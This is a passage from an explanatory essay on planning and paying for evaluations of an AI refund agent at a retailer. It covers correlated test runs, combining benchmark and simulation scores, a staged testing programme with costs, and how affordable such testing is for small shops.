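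| 1,000 | 3 | 2,143 | 0.14% |
| 300 | 10 | 1,071 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 30 | 441 | 0.68% |

However often the retailer repeats its 100 scenarios, they will never be worth more than 100/0.2 = 500 independent runs.

The correlation may be higher than 0.2. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had agents attempt the same questions up to 64 times and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. At 0.77, the retailer's 3,000 runs would give less information than 130 independent runs. These correlations are for right and wrong answers to general questions, so the correlation for rare wrong payments could be quite different.

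Mustahsan and colleagues recommend spreading a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible. But a new task may cost much more than another run of an existing one. Suppose each new scenario costs $200 to write and each run costs $5. With $26,500, the retailer could run 129 scenarios once each, or 100 scenarios 13 times each. At ρ = 0.2, the second option is equivalent to about 382 independent runs. Repeating scenarios is therefore better at those prices, but adding new ones is better if code can generate them for almost nothing.

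Repeats also reveal inconsistency, as they did in CEO-Bench.

Runs can be related in less obvious ways. *WorkWorlds* has 1,728 scores from 192 runs, but they come from only eight tasks, so the researchers treated each task as a unit when they calculated the uncertainty. They estimated a benefit of 8.7 percentage points from the experts' files, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6. Similarly, 10,000 claims in one simulated month share the same absent supervisor and policy change. The retailer would learn more from several shorter simulations with different staffing and events.

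### Stretching a simulation with a benchmark

A cheap benchmark can sometimes reduce the number of expensive runs. The retailer puts 500 claims through the simulation and also gives them to the agent as written cases. It then runs several thousand more written cases and calculates

adjusted score = simulation score on the shared cases + β × (benchmark score on the extra cases − benchmark score on the shared cases)

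If the 500 shared claims happen to be easier than usual, the agent will probably do better on them in the benchmark too, so the adjustment lowers the simulation score. The weight β depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. The correction for simulated customers used the same idea with a weight of 1.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, work out how much this helps. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls to this fraction of its former size:

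1 − r² × k/(k + n)

Here r is the correlation between the paired scores, n is the number of shared cases and k is the number of extra ones. If k is very large, the benchmark average is well measured and the fraction of variance that remains is about 1 − r². At r = 0.8, 36% remains, so 500 simulation runs are as informative as about 1,390 without the benchmark. At r = 0.3, 91% remains, so 500 runs are only as informative as about 550. More variance remains when there are fewer extra cases. With 500 runs and r = 0.8, 68% remains with 500 extra cases and 42% with 5,000.

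Luo and colleagues tried the method on robots. For self-driving cars at intersections, the correlation between real and simulated measurements was above 0.9, and the method cut the variance by up to 82.9%. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and the direct method reduced the variance hardly at all.

A benchmark that the agent has nearly mastered is of little use for this purpose. If the agent passes 98% of the claims as written cases but only 80% of them in the simulation, most of the claims it fails in the simulation must be ones it passed in the benchmark. The correlation between the two sets of pass-or-fail results cannot exceed 0.29, so at least 92% of the variance remains. The method estimates averages, so it also doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to rule out a rare disaster.

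The same method can also make a trial with real customers more precise. According to *Bridging Control Variates and Regression Adjustment in A/B Testing* (2025), Booking, Netflix, Meta and Microsoft use versions of it in live experiments. The retailer could adjust its results for the claims each customer made before the trial.

### A staged programme

These calculations are a reason to start with cheap tests and keep the expensive ones for the few systems that pass. The first stage may not need a model. *A Simulation-First Approach to AI Development* (Farrington, 2025) describes a London hospital that considered predicting which units of blood platelets its wards would return unused. Building the model would have required patient data and long approvals, so the team first simulated the blood bank and fed it invented predictions of varying accuracy. In the simulation, even moderately accurate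 predictions reduced waste, and the team went ahead with the model. Similarly, the retailer could use a simple program to escalate 10%, 20% or 30% of claims and see at what rate the clerks' queue becomes unmanageable.

The retailer should set the pass criteria before it sees any results. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that test results should directly determine whether an organisation approves a system, widens its role or withdraws it. The criteria should also take into account how well the clerks do without the agent, since Mondal and Bhardwaj define an AI system's usefulness as the change in what people can achieve because they used it. To measure this, a senior clerk could review a sample of last month's decisions. If the clerks pay 1.5% of invalid claims, the retailer may not need to prove that the agent pays fewer than 0.1%, except where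 cheats could exploit the agent's mistakes more easily than the clerks'.

We assume below that a written case costs $0.20, a simulation run costs $5, attackers cost $100 an hour and clerks cost $30 an hour.

| Stage | Test | Pass criterion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Five models on 300 written cases | Not clearly worse than the best model | $300 |
| Simulation | Two remaining systems, each run once on 600 scenarios | At most one wrong payment, and no more escalations than the clerks can handle | $6,000 |
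| Attack tests | Two attackers for two weeks, on the chosen system | No leaked order history and no payment that evades the limit | $16,000 |
| Limited trial | 1,500 claims for the agent and 1,500 for clerks over three months, with the agent's payments capped at $50 | Rate of wrong decisions less than two percentage points above the clerks' rate, after allowing for the margin of error | $4,500 for reviews |

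The first stage should eliminate only clear losers. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that differences in accuracy between agents may be too small for a benchmark to resolve. Suppose model A is right on 14 cases that model B gets wrong, and B is right on 8 that A gets wrong. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for such comparisons, uses only these disagreements:

(|14 − 8| − 1)²/(14 + 8) ≈ 1.1

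The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the retailer should keep both models or choose the cheaper one.

Testers can also save money at this stage by dropping tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) drew on 242 evaluations that had cost about $46,000, and Hugging Face reports that keeping only tasks of medium difficulty cut costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the agents' rankings. The retailer should not drop these tasks from the simulation, because it would no longer learn how often the agent fails on easy claims.

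One wrong payment in 600 runs gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the rate of wrong payments, just under the retailer's limit of 1%. In the trial, if the agent and the clerks each decide 2% of claims wrongly, the margin of error on the difference is about one percentage point. The retailer would need many more claims to enforce a much stricter criterion.

A pass applies only to the configuration that the retailer tested. Besides repeating its security tests after any change to the model, tools, data access or payout limit, the retailer should plan for these retests:

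- If the supplier changes the model or its instructions, the retailer reruns the benchmark and a sample of the simulation.
- If the refund policy or the payment software changes, the retailer updates the copy and reruns the affected scenarios.
- If the retailer cuts the number of clerks or relaxes their reviews, it repeats the parts of the simulation that involve them.
- If it starts selling in a new country, it checks its simulated customers against real ones and runs another small trial.

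The test itself needs maintenance. Li and colleagues had to fix faults in their original tasks and grading software before they could trust a larger comparison. The retailer should also expect to correct errors in its answer key and to add a test scenario after every serious mistake in live use.

### Who can afford it

The four stages cost $26,800. Building the simulation might take another 400 hours, or $24,000 at $60 an hour, if code can generate most of the scenarios. The total of about $51,000 equals two and a half months of the largest possible saving. A shop with 500 claims a month could save at most $1,000 a month. It would need more than four years to recover the cost, so few organisations of that size could justify the programme.

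The usual reply is that the retailer should compare the cost of testing with the cost of the failures it prevents:

value of a test = chance of a serious fault × chance that the test finds it × loss avoided − cost of the test

Suppose a forged delivery note lets attackers take $40,000 a month, and the retailer would need three months to notice. If there is a 30% chance that the agent has this fault and a two-in-three chance that attackers would find it, the test prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 2/3 × $120,000 = $24,000, which is more than the $16,000 it costs. If the chance of the fault is only 10%, the test prevents an expected loss of $8,000 and isn't worth its cost. Comparing the test's cost with the expected loss it prevents is the right approach, but the result depends on a probability that the retailer can only guess before testing.

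The retailer could also limit the damage instead of looking for the fault. With a $50 payout limit, the same fraud would cost $30,000 over three months, and the expected loss the test prevents would fall to $6,000. A small shop can therefore skip most of the programme if it starts with a low payout limit, has clerks handle larger payments and raises the limit slowly, though it gives up some savings by doing so.

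This calculation leaves out other people's losses. When the agent reveals a customer's address, or an honest customer gives up on a valid claim, the customer's loss may never appear in the retailer's accounts. The retailer should set minimum standards for those failures whether or not preventing them saves it money.

The reply is also of little use to independent evaluators, who don't receive the savings from the failures they prevent. Hugging Face argues that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach the technical limits of what they could test. It recommends publishing full evaluation records in a common format, so that others can use the results without paying to repeat the runs.

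Sharing would also help small retailers. A supplier could build one simulated refund desk for $24,000 and split the cost among a hundred customers, at $240 each. Each retailer would still have to add its own approval limits and payment tool. Each should also keep some scenarios secret from the supplier, because the supplier has an interest in passing its own test.
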